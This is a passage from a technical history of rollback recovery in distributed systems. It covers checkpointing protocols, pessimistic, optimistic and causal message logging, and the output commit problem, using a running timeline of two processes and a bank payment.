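| CG | 5 | 11 | 24 | 11% | 16% |
| LU | 4 | 10 | 34 | 13% | 26% |
| SP | 5 | 11 | 43 | 16% | 20% |

In every run, a process made at least twice as many forced checkpoints as local ones. The protocol by Hélary and colleagues did no better than the index rule on these programs, forcing between 10 and 14 checkpoints. The pattern rule did worst because the programs exchange partial results in regular rounds, which produces many suspicious patterns that never become cycles. Several processes also often took checkpoints to break the same suspected cycle.

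The index rule limits the number of forced checkpoints, and the measured counts came close to that limit. Only local checkpoints create new index values, and a process saves at most once for each value. With n processes that each make k local checkpoints, the index cannot exceed nk, so no process can make more than (n − 1)k forced checkpoints. For the four programs in the table, this limit is 18, 15, 12 and 15, against 15, 11, 10 and 11 measured. The limit also rises with the number of processes, which fits the study's simulations. In those, the number of forced checkpoints per process rose almost in proportion as the system grew from 4 to 8 and then 16 processes.

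The running times were also longer because when one process pauses to save, the others soon have to wait for its partial results. These delays add up if the processes save at different moments, whereas coordinated processes all pause together.

This autonomy was hard to use. The programs offered few obvious times to save, and a local checkpoint taken soon after a forced one protects almost no new work while triggering further saves in other processes. When Alvisi and colleagues let processes skip a local checkpoint if a forced one had occurred in the previous 90 seconds, the BT program under the index rule needed 3 local and 7 forced checkpoints instead of 6 and 15. The total fell by about half, but forced checkpoints still outnumbered local ones by more than two to one. Operators also could not estimate the storage a run would need, because the number of checkpoints depended on the program,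 the number of processes and their communication pattern.

Alvisi and colleagues stress that their results hold only for the programs they studied. Those programs were tightly coupled, which suits communication-induced checkpointing badly. In the simulations, it performed best when messages were few and irregular. The upper limit suggests that the index rule's growth with system size holds more generally, though a real program may stay well below that limit.

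Garcia, Vieira and Buzato (2017), in *A Rollback in the History of Communication-Induced Checkpointing*, describe the protocol by Hélary and colleagues as having been, for many years, the most efficient one that uses logical clocks. They measure efficiency by the number of forced checkpoints, and the protocol's advantage over the index rule was negligible in the four benchmarks.

### The case for coordination

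By 2002, Elnozahy and colleagues had concluded that coordinated checkpointing was better on balance than uncoordinated checkpointing. Many of the older protocols dated from a time when sending messages between machines added far more overhead than writing to stable storage, so designers accepted extra writes to avoid extra messages. Processors and networks then became much faster while disks did not, and writing the saved state became the main source of overhead. The few messages needed for coordination added negligible overhead by comparison.

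Two techniques reduce the overhead of writing checkpoints, with or without coordination. In concurrent checkpointing, the system marks the program's memory as protected and copies it to disk while the program runs. If the program tries to change a page that has not yet reached the disk, the system first copies the old contents. Incremental checkpointing writes only the pages that have changed since the last save. With both in use, coordinated and uncoordinated saves have essentially the same overhead, so saving independently brings no gain to offset the domino effect, the extra stored checkpoints and the work of deleting them.

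Alvisi and colleagues found that communication-induced protocols work poorly with concurrent saving. A process may send a message during a background save and force the receiver to save too. If the sender crashes before its own save finishes, the receiver's forced checkpoint may be useless. To prevent this, the sender must hold back outgoing messages until its save is complete. The team debated doing so but accepted the risk, since failures are rare.

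*Rollback-Recovery*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, lists scalability as the one disadvantage of coordinated checkpointing. Every process takes part, and a process that briefly stops sending messages can delay the processes waiting for them, which then delay others.

The larger cost is that one crash sends everyone back. Let C be the time needed to write a global checkpoint, T the time between checkpoints, and M the average time between failures anywhere in the machine. Saving takes up a fraction C/T of the running time. Each failure discards half an interval on average, which costs a further T/2M. The sum is smallest at

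T = √(2CM)

where the two costs are equal and together come to √(2C/M).

Suppose each computer fails once in five years and a checkpoint takes ten minutes. In a system of a hundred computers, one then fails about every 18 days, and checkpointing and redoing lost work together take a little under 3% of the running time. With ten thousand computers, one fails about every four and a half hours, and the share rises to about 28%, even if a checkpoint still takes only ten minutes.

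This supports the survey's remark that the choice of checkpoint interval rarely matters in practice, but only for small systems. On very large ones it matters a great deal. The argument about messages has held up better. Large scientific machines have mostly kept to coordinated checkpoints, and their main difficulty is still the time it takes to write the state. Engineers therefore try to reduce the checkpoint time C. In the calculation, cutting it from ten minutes to one lowers the overhead on ten thousand computers to about 9%. One way to reduce it is to keep recovery data in the memory of other machines instead of on disk.

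Even with faster checkpoint writes, coordinated checkpointing has two drawbacks. When a process crashes, the others also lose their work since the last checkpoint, and an output must wait for a global checkpoint before it can leave the system.

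## 1985 to 1998: message logging and exact replay

Message logging avoids both drawbacks by making a crashed process repeat exactly what it did before the crash. The restarted process resends every message the other processes received from it, so they do not need to roll back. Strom and Yemini built a recovery method on this idea in the mid-1980s, and they call the idea repeatable execution in their patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*.

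Most of what a program does follows from its state. Given the same memory contents, a loop runs the same number of times and a sum comes out the same. Events that can turn out differently in a rerun are called nondeterministic. The usual example is the arrival of a message, since the network may deliver two messages in either order. Others include clock readings, interrupts and the sampled output of a language model. Sending a message is deterministic, because the sender's state determines what it sends.

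An execution is a series of state intervals, each of which begins with a nondeterministic event and runs deterministically until the next one. The piecewise deterministic assumption is that the recovery system can identify all nondeterministic events and record enough about each to replay it. The record for one event is called its determinant.

*Egida*, a toolkit by Rao, Alvisi and Vin that assembles recovery protocols from ready-made parts, uses a determinant with four fields for the arrival of a message: the sender, the message's sequence number at the sender, the receiver, and the message's place in the receiver's delivery order. These fields identify the message and the point in the rerun where it belongs. They don't include its content, so replay also needs a copy of the message. For a clock reading, the determinant is the time that the program read.

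### Replaying the timeline

In the timeline of P and Q, Q saves a checkpoint at 50, sends P a message at 52 and crashes at 55. Without logging, P had to return to 40, because nothing guaranteed that Q would send the same message again. Under the piecewise deterministic assumption, Q reaches the same state and sends the same message when it restarts from 50, because it received nothing after that checkpoint. P recognizes the duplicate by its number and discards it. Q repeats 5 units of work and P loses none.

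Q did not need a log for this. If it had crashed at 49, it would have restarted from 30 and needed the content of the message that arrived from P at 46, along with a determinant showing that it was the third message Q received. Q would resend its message from time 35, which P would discard, and then read P's message from the log at the same point in its execution as before. Replay usually runs faster than the original execution because the process doesn't have to wait for messages to arrive.

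Now suppose that Q also has an input at 51, when it reads the clock and finds that a special offer is still open. At 52 it sends P an order, and at 55 it crashes with the clock reading only in its working memory. By the time Q has restarted, the offer has closed, so Q sends no order. P never crashed, but it is now an orphan because its state includes an order that followed from a reading no process can reproduce.

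P has to undo the receipt of the order, but its rollback doesn't spread. P restores its checkpoint from 40 and replays to just before the order arrived at 53. It received no other messages between 40 and 53, so it sends the same message at 45 as before, and Q discards the duplicate. Without logging, P's return to 40 erased that message and forced Q back to 30.

Logging an event is not always enough to recover the state that follows it. If Q had logged another input at 54 but not the clock reading at 51, the interval starting at 54 would be stable, meaning its determinant was in stable storage. But it would not be recoverable, because replay could not get past 51.

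### The no-orphans condition

In his 1996 thesis, Lorenzo Alvisi stated exactly when a crash can create an orphan, and he and Keith Marzullo developed the idea further in a 1998 article. For a nondeterministic event e, the condition uses three terms:

- Depend(e) is the set of processes whose state depends on e, including the process where e occurred.
- Log(e) is the set of processes that hold a copy of e's determinant in working memory.
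- Stable(e) is true if e's determinant is in stable storage.

The condition is

∀e: ¬Stable(e) ⇒ Depend(e) ⊆ Log(e)

If the determinant of an event is not yet in stable storage, every process that depends on the event must hold a copy of the determinant.

To see why this rules out orphans, suppose some processes crash while e's determinant is still only in working memory. Any surviving process that depends on e has a copy of the determinant, which recovery can use to replay e. If no copy survives, every process in Log(e) has crashed, and therefore so has every process in Depend(e), so no survivor depends on e.

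In the timeline, let e be the clock reading at 51. Until 53, only Q depends on e and Q holds its determinant, so the condition is met. When the order reaches P at 53, P joins Depend(e) but not Log(e), so P will become an orphan if Q crashes. In pessimistic logging, Q prevents this by writing the determinant to stable storage before it sends the order. In causal logging, Q prevents it by sending P a copy of the determinant with the order. Optimistic logging lets the condition fail for a while and repairs the damage after a crash.

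### Pessimistic logging

Pessimistic logging is designed as if a crash could follow any event. In its simplest form, a process writes each determinant to stable storage before the event can affect anything, which strengthens the condition to

∀e: ¬Stable(e) ⇒ |Depend(e)| = 0

If the write takes one time unit, Q reads the clock at 51, waits until 52 and sends its order at 53. The crash at 55 then affects only Q, which restarts from 50, takes the clock reading from the log and sends the order again. Surviving processes never roll back. Each process needs to keep only its latest checkpoint and the determinants recorded since.

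The price is a wait at every nondeterministic event. A weaker rule shortens it by allowing one process, the one where the event occurred, to depend on an unlogged event:

∀e: ¬Stable(e) ⇒ |Depend(e)| ≤ 1

Q can now act on the clock reading immediately, as long as it finishes the write before it next sends a message. If it reads five inputs between two messages, one write can cover them all. But Q still has to wait before sending each message, and a crash before the write may destroy the last inputs. If those inputs were messages and Q held the only copies, losing them would be a problem for programs that expect reliable delivery.

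Faster storage also helps. Elnozahy and colleagues put logging to non-volatile semiconductor memory at orders of magnitude cheaper than logging to magnetic disk. David Johnson and Willy Zwaenepoel of Rice University found a way to avoid both the disk and special hardware, which they published in 1987. In sender-based logging, the machine that sends a message keeps the log of it in its own working memory. For the message that P sends to Q at 45, this works as follows:

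1. P stores a copy of the message in its memory and sends it.
2. Q takes delivery, notes that this is its third message, and includes that number in its acknowledgement.
3. P adds the number to its copy, which completes the log entry.

Q can use the message in the meantime, but under the weaker rule it has to hold back its own messages until the log entry is complete. If Q crashes at 49, it restarts from 30 and gets the message and its position from P.

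If P and Q crash together, the log disappears with P's memory, so the method survives only one failure at a time. The original method also cannot handle the clock reading at 51, because no other process sent it, so none has a copy. Rao and colleagues used their toolkit to specify a version that survives f simultaneous failures. A process broadcasts each determinant to the others and sends no messages of its own until at least f of them confirm receipt.

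### Optimistic logging

Optimistic logging relies on crashes being rare. A process keeps determinants in working memory and writes them to stable storage in the background. If Q's background write finishes at 54, the crash at 55 does no harm. If it doesn't, P becomes an orphan and has to roll back. The no-orphans condition may therefore fail while the system runs, but must hold again by the end of recovery.

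P needs a way to detect that it is an orphan. In Strom and Yemini's method, each process keeps a dependency vector, which records, for each process, the latest state interval that its own state depends on, and attaches this vector to every message it sends. The receiver compares the vector with its own, keeps the larger number in each position, and then raises its own entry for the new interval it is starting.

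The table gives the vectors in the timeline, with P's entry first. Each process starts in interval 0.

| Time | Event | New vector (P, Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Q receives P's message | Q: (0, 1) |
| 16 | P receives Q's message | P: (1, 1) |
| 26 | Q receives P's message | Q: (1, 2) |
| 36 | P receives Q's message | P: (2, 2) |
| 46 | Q receives P's message | Q: (2, 3) |
| 51 | Q reads the clock | Q: (2, 4) |
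| 53 | P receives Q's order | P: (3, 4) |

After the crash, Q can recover only as far as its interval 3, so it announces that interval 4 is lost. P's vector has a 4 in Q's position, which makes P an orphan. P's previous vector, (2, 2), does not include the lost interval, so P rolls back and replays to the end of its interval 2, just before the order arrived.

Interval numbers alone can be ambiguous. When Q reads the clock again after restarting, it starts a new interval 4, and a message from the old interval 4 might still be in the network. Strom and Yemini therefore add an incarnation number, which increases whenever a process rolls back, so the receiver can tell messages from the two intervals apart.

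Some systems attach only the sender's current interval number to each message. This makes messages smaller, but the processes have to reconstruct the indirect dependencies during recovery.

Johnson and Zwaenepoel proved in *Recovery in Distributed Systems Using Optimistic Message Logging and Checkpointing* (1988) that there is always a single best state to which the system can return, no matter how the processes log messages. They call it the maximum recoverable state. It never moves backward as the system runs, and if the processes eventually log every message, the domino effect cannot occur. In the timeline with the lost clock reading, the maximum recoverable state consists of P's state just before 53 and Q's state just before 51.

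Processes may also have to keep several checkpoints. If P had saved a checkpoint at 54, that checkpoint would have contained the orphaned order and been useless after the crash. P could have deleted its checkpoint from 40 only once it knew that Q had logged the clock reading.

### Exponential rollbacks

In Strom and Yemini's recovery method, a process that rolls back announces it, and each process that finds itself an orphan also rolls back and announces it. The processes don't have to stop and agree on a common state. But A. P. Sistla and Jennifer Welch pointed out in 1989 that one crash can make the same process roll back many times.

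Suppose process 0 crashes and loses an interval on which all the other processes, numbered 1, 2 and so on, depend. Process 1 receives the announcement from process 0, rolls back once and makes its own announcement. Process 2 has received messages from both. If the announcement from process 1 reaches it first, it rolls back far enough to undo what process 1 sent it. When the announcement from process 0 arrives, process 2 has to roll back further to undo an earlier message from process 0. It has then rolled back twice and made two announcements.

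Process 3 can receive one announcement from process 0, one from process 1 and two from process 2, so it may roll back four times. In the worst order of arrival, process i rolls back once for each announcement by every process before it:

1 + (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(i−2)) = 2^(i−1)

Elnozahy and colleagues present a constructed scenario in which process 10 could roll back 512 times after a single crash because every announcement arrives at the worst moment. They do not report that any running system behaved this way.

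Sistla and Welch removed the problem by having processes announce only failures. Rollback announcements are unnecessary if each process has a full dependency vector, because process 2's own vector records its dependency on the lost interval of process 0, even if that dependency came through process 1. Another solution is to attach the original failure announcement to every rollback announcement that follows from it. Whichever announcement reaches process 2 first then identifies the failure of process 0, so process 2 rolls back directly to the right state. With either method, no process rolls back more than once for one failure.

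### Causal logging and Manetho

Causal logging meets the no-orphans condition without waiting for stable storage. When a process sends a message, it attaches the determinants of all events that led up to the message and are not yet in stable storage. The receiver adds them to its own log before processing the message, so it never depends on an event whose determinant it lacks.

In the timeline, Q attaches the clock reading to the order it sends at 52. After the crash, Q restarts from 50 and P supplies the reading. Q again treats the offer as open and sends the same order, so P keeps its state. If P had crashed too, both copies of the reading would be lost, but no surviving process would depend on it, and Q could safely read the clock again.

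Manetho, a system built at Rice University, was an early implementation of this idea. Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel, in *Manetho* (1992), describe its main data structure, the antecedence graph. A process's graph has a node for every state interval that happened before the process's current state. If a message started the interval, the node records the sender, the receiver, the number of the new interval and the message's identifier. The message's content stays in the sender's memory, as in sender-based logging. Two edges lead into the node, one from the receiver's previous interval and one from the interval in which the sender sent the message. For an internal event such as a clock reading, the node records what is needed to replay it.

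Conceptually, every message carries the sender's whole graph, which would soon become unmanageable. Manetho therefore leaves out the parts that the receiver already has or that are already in stable storage. When Q saves at 50, it also saves its graph, so the order at 52 has to carry only one new node, for the clock reading.

When Q crashes, it recovers as follows:

1. Q restores its checkpoint, message log and graph from stable storage and gives itself a new incarnation number.
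2. It asks every other process for the part of its graph that leads up to Q's latest known interval. Each process saves its own graph before replying. For the time being, it also rejects any message that depends on a later interval of Q.
3. Q combines the replies to find the last interval it has to reach, which here is the one that began at 51. It sends everyone the current incarnation numbers, so that they can recognise and reject messages from before the crash.
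4. Q replays its execution up to that interval, asking senders for the messages it needs. It stores the messages it would have sent in its own log without sending them.

The procedure survives any number of crashes, including crashes during recovery. Processes answer requests from others while they recover, so two recovering processes can't get stuck waiting for each other. Surviving processes don't roll back, and a crashed process returns only to its latest checkpoint, so processes don't need to keep older ones. Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel accepted a more complex recovery procedure in exchange, reasoning that failures are infrequent in modern systems.

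Manetho keeps passing determinants on until they are in stable storage, because it is meant to survive the failure of every process at once. Alvisi's family-based logging protocols, which Elnozahy and colleagues describe, only have to survive f failures. They stop passing on a determinant once f + 1 machines have it in memory, since f failures can't destroy every copy. Stable(e) is then true once |Log(e)| > f. If f is 1, the clock reading is safe once it reaches P, and P doesn't need to include it in its own messages. When f is smaller than the number of processes, these protocols use stable storage only for checkpoints.

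### Events that are hard to replay

All three families rely on the piecewise deterministic assumption, and how well it holds depends on the implementation. A system that logs only messages can't reproduce a program that also responds to interrupts. Elnozahy and colleagues sort the requests that programs make to the operating system into three groups:

- A request for the identity of the user running the program gives the same answer each time, so the system can simply repeat it.
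- The answer to a request for the time of day has to come from the log, as with Q's clock reading.
- A request to allocate memory or create a new process changes the program's surroundings. The system has to log the result and also carry out the request again during recovery, and getting the same result a second time can be very difficult.

Interrupts are harder because they can arrive between any two instructions, and recovery must deliver them at the same point in the rerun. Some systems turn them into ordinary messages, or hold them until the program asks for them. A more precise method counts the instructions the program has executed since the last interrupt and logs the count. During recovery, the system delivers the interrupt after the same number of instructions. J. Hamilton Slye and Elnozahy found in 1998 that counting instructions this way slowed a range of programs by less than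 6%.

Programs whose threads share memory pose another problem, because the result can depend on which thread reaches a piece of data first. Recovery systems handle this by supplying their own locks and logging each use, which produces large logs and slows memory access. If a programmer forgets a lock, exact replay may be impossible.

### Measured overhead

Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel report that experience with an implementation of Manetho showed that maintaining the graph and the message logs added little overhead. Their 1992 paper covers the protocol and its proof but includes no measurements, leaving performance to a separate technical report.

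More specific figures exist for related systems from the same university. Johnson and Zwaenepoel's *Distributed System Fault Tolerance Using Sender-Based Message Logging* reports that logging added about 25% to the time taken by communication operations in the V-System operating system on SUN-3/60 workstations. Johnson (1990) reported in a message to an online discussion group that logging added less than 1% to the running time of a program that solved a system of 300 equations on eight machines. Saving a checkpoint every 15 seconds added less than another 2%.

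The two kinds of figure are compatible because the effect of logging on a program depends on how much the program communicates. If logging makes communication 25% slower, a program that spends 4% of its time communicating slows down by 1%, and one that spends half its time communicating slows down by 12.5%. This may also explain the less favourable result in *The Performance of Independent Checkpointing in Distributed Systems*. In its tests on several kinds of parallel program, checkpointing added very little overhead but message logging added a sizeable amount, and the method suited long-running programs that exchange little data.

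Part of the overhead comes from copying each message into the log. A sender can copy a message after sending it, but a receiver has to copy it while the program waits. In 1994, Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel published measurements that supported the view that logging at the sender is better. They also reduced the overhead for programs that communicate heavily by using copy-on-write, which makes a separate copy only if the program changes the data.

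With sender-based logging, if several processes fail at once, some of the messages they need are lost from the senders' memory, and the senders must run again to regenerate them. To speed up recovery, Rao and colleagues specified a hybrid that adds a second log, which the receiver writes to disk in the background.

### Why commercial systems used pessimistic logging

In 2002, Elnozahy and colleagues knew of only two commercial implementations of message logging, and both used pessimistic rather than optimistic or causal logging. One was Targon/32, a fault-tolerant version of Unix by Anita Borg and colleagues. The other was a system for telecommunication applications.

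Their explanation is that pessimistic logging makes recovery simple. The experimental systems had shown that protocols could have low overhead in normal operation, and that recovery was the hard part. With pessimistic logging, a crashed process recovers from its own checkpoint and log while the others keep running. With optimistic or causal logging, the crashed process needs information from the others, and under optimistic logging some of them may have to roll back. Simplicity is also valuable because recovery code runs rarely, and only after a failure. Both commercial systems served applications that could tolerate the slower normal operation of pessimistic logging.

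Targon/32 reduced that slowdown with a dedicated hardware bus that delivered every message to both the receiver and a backup on another machine without holding up the program. Strom and Yemini objected to an earlier design by Borg's team because each message required the sender, the receiver and both their backups to synchronise. That design also could not recover if the machines holding a process and its backup failed together.

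Targon/32 did not do well commercially. Elnozahy and colleagues did not know why, but suspected that its special hardware and extensive changes to the operating system had made it expensive. Rollback recovery in general had little commercial success. *Lightweight Fault-Tolerance*, a project page by researchers in Alvisi's group at UT Austin, says that there are about 300 papers on rollback recovery but that builders of reliable distributed applications seldom use it.

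The main reason for logging changed during this period. Researchers first valued it because it let processes save their states independently without risking the domino effect. In 1994, Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel found that logging performed better with coordinated checkpoints, which also made it unnecessary to write the senders' logs to disk. Coordinated checkpoints already prevent the domino effect, so the main remaining reason to log was to let programs release output without waiting for a global checkpoint.

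## 1985 to 2002: the output commit problem

So far P and Q have exchanged messages only with each other. Now suppose that at 52 Q sends P an order to buy goods on special offer, and at 54 P instructs its bank to pay the seller 500 euros. Q crashes at 55. As before, Q sent the order because it had read its clock at 51 and found the offer still open, and that reading existed only in Q's working memory.

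P never crashed, and its instruction was correct when P sent it. But Q restarts from 50, reads its clock after the offer has closed and sends no order, so P has to return to its state just before 53. The bank's ledger now shows a payment of 500 euros, but P and Q have no record of a purchase. If the offer is still open when Q rereads the clock, Q sends another order and P pays again. The ledger then shows two payments, but P has a record of only one. With uncoordinated checkpoints and no logs, both processes go back to 0, and the mismatch with the bank is the same.

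### Deriving the rule

To prevent this, a system must not release an output until it can recover the state that sent it, whatever fails afterwards. Elnozahy and colleagues trace the name "output commit problem" to Strom and Yemini's 1985 paper.

The rule follows from the definition of a consistent global state. The bank has received the payment and cannot roll back, so every state the system might recover to must show the payment as sent. A state in which P sends the payment at 54 must also include everything that happened before it: the arrival of the order at 53, its sending at 52 and the clock reading at 51. P's own records are not enough, because the payment also depends on an event in Q.

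The no-orphans condition from the theory of message logging leads to the same place. It requires that if the determinant of an event e is not yet in stable storage, every process that depends on e holds a copy of it. Treat the outside world as a process W. Once an output o leaves, W depends on every event that happened before o. But W keeps no determinants for the system, so the condition can hold only if all of them are in stable storage:

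e → o ⇒ Stable(e)

Here e is any nondeterministic event and the first arrow means "happened before". A checkpoint that includes e also suffices, provided it belongs to a consistent set that recovery can restore. Optimistic logging can temporarily violate the no-orphans condition between ordinary processes, because an orphan can roll back, but it cannot do so with W, which cannot roll back.

Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000), in *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, turned the rule into a theorem called Save-work. Recovery from crashes is guaranteed to be consistent if and only if each process saves all its nondeterministic events that happened before an output or before another save. In their example, a program flips a coin and prints the result. If it prints "heads", crashes, flips again and prints "tails", the user has seen output that no correct run produces.

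The words "or before another save" cover a less obvious danger. Suppose P overwrites its only checkpoint at 54 with a state that includes Q's order, and Q then loses the clock reading. P is now an orphan with no earlier checkpoint to return to. It can never again release an output without breaking the rule, because everything it does depends on the lost reading.

The "only if" half of the theorem assumes that any nondeterministic event might change the output, though many don't. If Q had read its clock only to timestamp a diary entry, a different reading on the rerun would not have affected the payment, but a recovery system that cannot interpret the program has to protect the reading anyway.

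Deterministic work, however, needs no protection. If P had received nothing since its checkpoint at 40 and had paid a fixed fee at 48, a rerun from that checkpoint would make the same payment. P can therefore release the fee at once, as long as recovery can restore the checkpoint.

### The wait under each scheme

How long the 500 euros must wait depends on how much of the payment's history is already in stable storage at time 54. For a rough comparison, assume that writing a checkpoint takes 2 seconds, writing a log record takes 5 milliseconds, and a message to another machine and its reply together take 1 millisecond. These figures are illustrative and unrelated to the timeline's units.

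Under coordinated checkpointing, the last global checkpoint, from around 50, does not include the order or the payment, so P has to start a new one. P and Q write their states at the same time, Q confirms, and the payment can leave after about 2.001 seconds. Checkpointing fewer processes doesn't help here, because P's state includes a message from Q, so Q has to save too. Concurrent checkpointing lets both programs continue during the write, but the payment still has to wait until the last page is written.

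If Q crashes before it confirms, the attempt fails and both processes return to the checkpoint from around 50. The system never sent the payment, so its state matches the bank's records.

A program that produces ten outputs a second can't take a 2-second checkpoint for each one, but it can hold outputs back and release them in batches. An output that arrives during a checkpoint waits an average of 1 second for that checkpoint to finish, then 2 seconds for the next one, which includes it. The average wait is therefore 3 seconds, even if the system does nothing but write checkpoints. According to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, every output requires a coordinated checkpoint, and the overhead is high for programs with frequent input and output.

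Communication-induced checkpointing is no faster. Under the index rule, P's latest checkpoint is the one it was forced to take at 53, just before it processed the order. P has to take another checkpoint and ask Q for a matching one, because Q took its latest checkpoint at 50, before it sent the order.

Under strict pessimistic logging, P does nothing further, because Q wrote its clock reading to stable storage before acting on it, and P did the same with the arrival of the order. Under the weaker form, a process may act on an event before logging it, so P may still have to write the arrival at 54, which takes 5 milliseconds.

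Under optimistic logging, P must write its own determinant and confirm that Q has written the clock reading. P's write and its request to Q can overlap, so the wait is 6 milliseconds, 1 for the messages and 5 for Q's write. If Q's background write has already finished and P knows it, P does not have to wait for Q.

Q might in turn depend on a third process, and so on. A full dependency vector identifies all of these processes, so P can send its requests to them at the same time and the wait stays at 6 milliseconds. If messages carry only the sender's own interval number, each process has to pass the request on to the one before it. Along a chain of ten processes, the wait grows to about 15 milliseconds, 10 for messages and 5 for the last write. Elnozahy and colleagues make the general point that full vectors speed up output commit.

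Under causal logging, the clock reading reaches P with the order. P writes the reading to stable storage along with the determinant for the order's arrival, and the payment can go out after this one local write of 5 milliseconds. P doesn't have to save the text of the order. If both processes crash, Q can restart from 50, take the reading from P's record and produce the same order again. Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel built Manetho this way. They also let a process start work on an input immediately, but it has to save the input before it next sends anything.

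| Scheme | What must happen before the payment leaves | Wait at the output |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated checkpointing | P and Q save a new global checkpoint | 2.001 s |
| Communication-induced checkpointing | P saves and has Q save too | 2.001 s |
| Pessimistic logging, strict form | nothing further | none |
| Pessimistic logging, weaker form | P writes the order's arrival | 5 ms |
| Optimistic logging | P writes the order's arrival, Q writes the clock reading and confirms | 6 ms |
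| Causal logging | P writes both determinants | 5 ms |

The zero in the table understates the delay of pessimistic logging, because the process has already waited 5 milliseconds at every earlier event. A process that receives a thousand messages for each output spends 5 seconds per output on log writes under strict pessimistic logging, but waits for only one write under causal logging. If every message leads to an output, the process waits equally long under both methods.

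Optimistic and causal logging differ by only 1 millisecond, but optimistic logging also needs Q to answer. In the timeline, Q crashes at 55, before it can confirm anything. Under optimistic logging, P has to hold the payment, and if the clock reading is lost, P rolls back and never sends the payment. The result is consistent, but the purchase fails because Q crashed. Under causal logging, P can pay whether or not Q is running, and Q then recovers to a state that agrees with the payment.

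A system that tolerates fewer failures may not need the disk write at all. If it has to survive only one failure, Alvisi's family-based protocols already treat the clock reading as safe at time 54. P only has to copy its own determinant, for the order's arrival, to one other machine, which takes 1 millisecond.

### Output without coordinated checkpoints

The survey by Elnozahy and colleagues lists output commit as "not possible" under uncoordinated checkpointing in its comparison table, but its text says only that frequent output requires global coordination.

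The timeline shows why the table is right about processes that actually act alone. Suppose P saves its state at 54, immediately after ordering the payment, and then releases the payment. When Q returns to 50, it undoes its send at 52, but P's new checkpoint includes the receipt of that message. The checkpoint is therefore useless, and both processes go back to 0 as before. Waiting doesn't help either, because if the pattern of saves and messages continues, the recovery line stays at 0 and the payment is never safe to release.

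If the processes give up some independence, they can pool their dependency records and calculate the recovery line, which is how far back a crash could take them. If the line is past the output, P can release it. In the timeline, they would learn only that the payment is unsafe, and the line moves only if Q saves after 52 and P saves after 54. Those two checkpoints are consistent, but by taking them the processes have in effect taken a coordinated checkpoint. Output is therefore impossible under the scheme as defined, though a system could send it by coordinating each time.

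### A crash between acting and recording

Meeting the rule guarantees that P can return to the state that ordered the payment. It doesn't tell P whether the payment actually left.

Suppose P has written everything the rule requires, but P itself crashes around the time it contacts the bank. If P records the payment as made before instructing the bank, a crash between the two steps means the seller never gets the money, although P's records show it as paid. If P instructs the bank first, a crash before it records the payment leads it to pay twice.

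P can't remove the choice by keeping more records. Its stable storage is the same whether it crashes just before the instruction leaves or just after, because sending the instruction writes nothing to P's disk. The restarted P therefore has to do the same thing in both cases. If it sends the instruction, the seller receives 1,000 euros when the crash came after the first sending, and if it doesn't, the seller receives nothing when the crash came before. From a note such as "about to pay", P can learn that a payment is in doubt, but not whether the instruction was sent.

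Whether a repeated output counts as an error depends on the definition of correct recovery. Lowell and colleagues accept a recovered run if its output differs from that of some correct run only by repeats of earlier outputs, because they consider repeats very hard to prevent and think users can probably overlook them. Users could plausibly overlook repeated text on a screen, which was the output of most of the programs they tested, but not a repeated payment. Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel use a stricter definition, under which two runs are equivalent only if they produce the same sequence of output. They prove that recovery will restore every state that released an output, and that no lost state released one. These results don't determine what happens to an output if the crash comes after the save but before the send.

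The missing information has to come from the receiver. If the bank can recognise and ignore a repeated instruction, P can always send it again. If P can ask the bank whether the payment went through, it can check before deciding whether to resend.

### "Real" actions

Database researchers had encountered the problem before Strom and Yemini named it. A transaction is a group of actions that a system carries out either completely or not at all. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts actions into three kinds. Writing to a scratch file is an unprotected action, which the system need neither undo nor redo. Changing a database record is a protected action, which the system must be able to undo or redo. Dispensing cash or moving an aeroplane's wing flaps is a real action, which nobody can undo.

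Gray illustrated the limit of undoing with the Greek myth of Theseus, who unrolled a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and killed the Minotaur. Following the string back out reversed his entry but did not bring the Minotaur back to life.

Gray also described a database version of the conflict between rollback and output. If one transaction reads another's results and the other then aborts, the reader has to abort too, but it may already have committed. His answer was to hide a transaction's changes from other transactions until it commits. For real actions, he proposed the following procedure:

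1. While the transaction runs, the system does not carry out the real action. It writes a record of it to a log.
2. When the transaction commits, the system works through the log and carries out the actions for the first time.
3. Each action has a name, such as a sequence number. If a crash interrupts the work, the system starts on the log again, and the numbers allow duplicates to be discarded.

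The log ensures that nothing is lost, and the numbers make repeats harmless. This avoids the dilemma, but only if the receiving end stores the last number it acted on. A cash dispenser with a small memory could do that, but the outside-world process in the classical model could not, because it keeps no state for the system. The two accounts therefore differ less about recovery than about what the device can be expected to do.

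Elnozahy and colleagues cite Randy Pausch's 1988 thesis for the point that a system can't rely on the outside world to roll back. Pausch, too, had worked on transactions, having helped build TABS, a prototype at Carnegie Mellon University. *Distributed Transactions for Reliable Systems*, by Spector, Daniels and colleagues, describes TABS as supporting distributed transactions on user-defined object types.

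For devices that can't discard repeats, a program can sometimes look at the device instead. *Recovery Procedure for State C*, a slide from a University of Washington course, gives the steps for an operation on a physical device. Take a printer that counts the tickets it has issued:

1. The program looks for a count that an earlier attempt at the same ticket may have logged. If there is one and the printer now shows a different count, the program asks the operator whether to stop.
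2. Otherwise, it logs the current count together with the ticket's identifier. This record stays even if the transaction later aborts.
3. It prints the ticket.

If the count hasn't changed since the earlier attempt, no ticket came out and the program can safely print. If it has changed, a ticket came out, but it may not have been this one, or it may have jammed on the way, so a person has to check. The record has to survive an aborted transaction so that the next attempt has a count to compare against.

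Another slide from the course, *Optimizations*, advises designers to work hard at making operations safe to repeat. For instance, a receipt that carries the request's serial number can go out twice without confusing anyone.

Better delivery inside the system doesn't remove the need for such measures. In *Implementing Recoverable Requests Using Queues*, Bernstein, Hsu and Mann studied how to move requests reliably between clients and servers using queues that survive crashes. Such a queue can keep a payment instruction safe for as long as necessary, but a program eventually has to take the instruction out and act on it, and that program can crash after making the payment but before recording it.

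### Saving the fault along with the work

Everything so far has assumed the fail-stop model, in which a process does nothing wrong before it crashes. Lowell and colleagues asked what happens when a bug causes the crash. A checkpoint may then already contain the damage, as with the design errors that recovery blocks were meant to handle.

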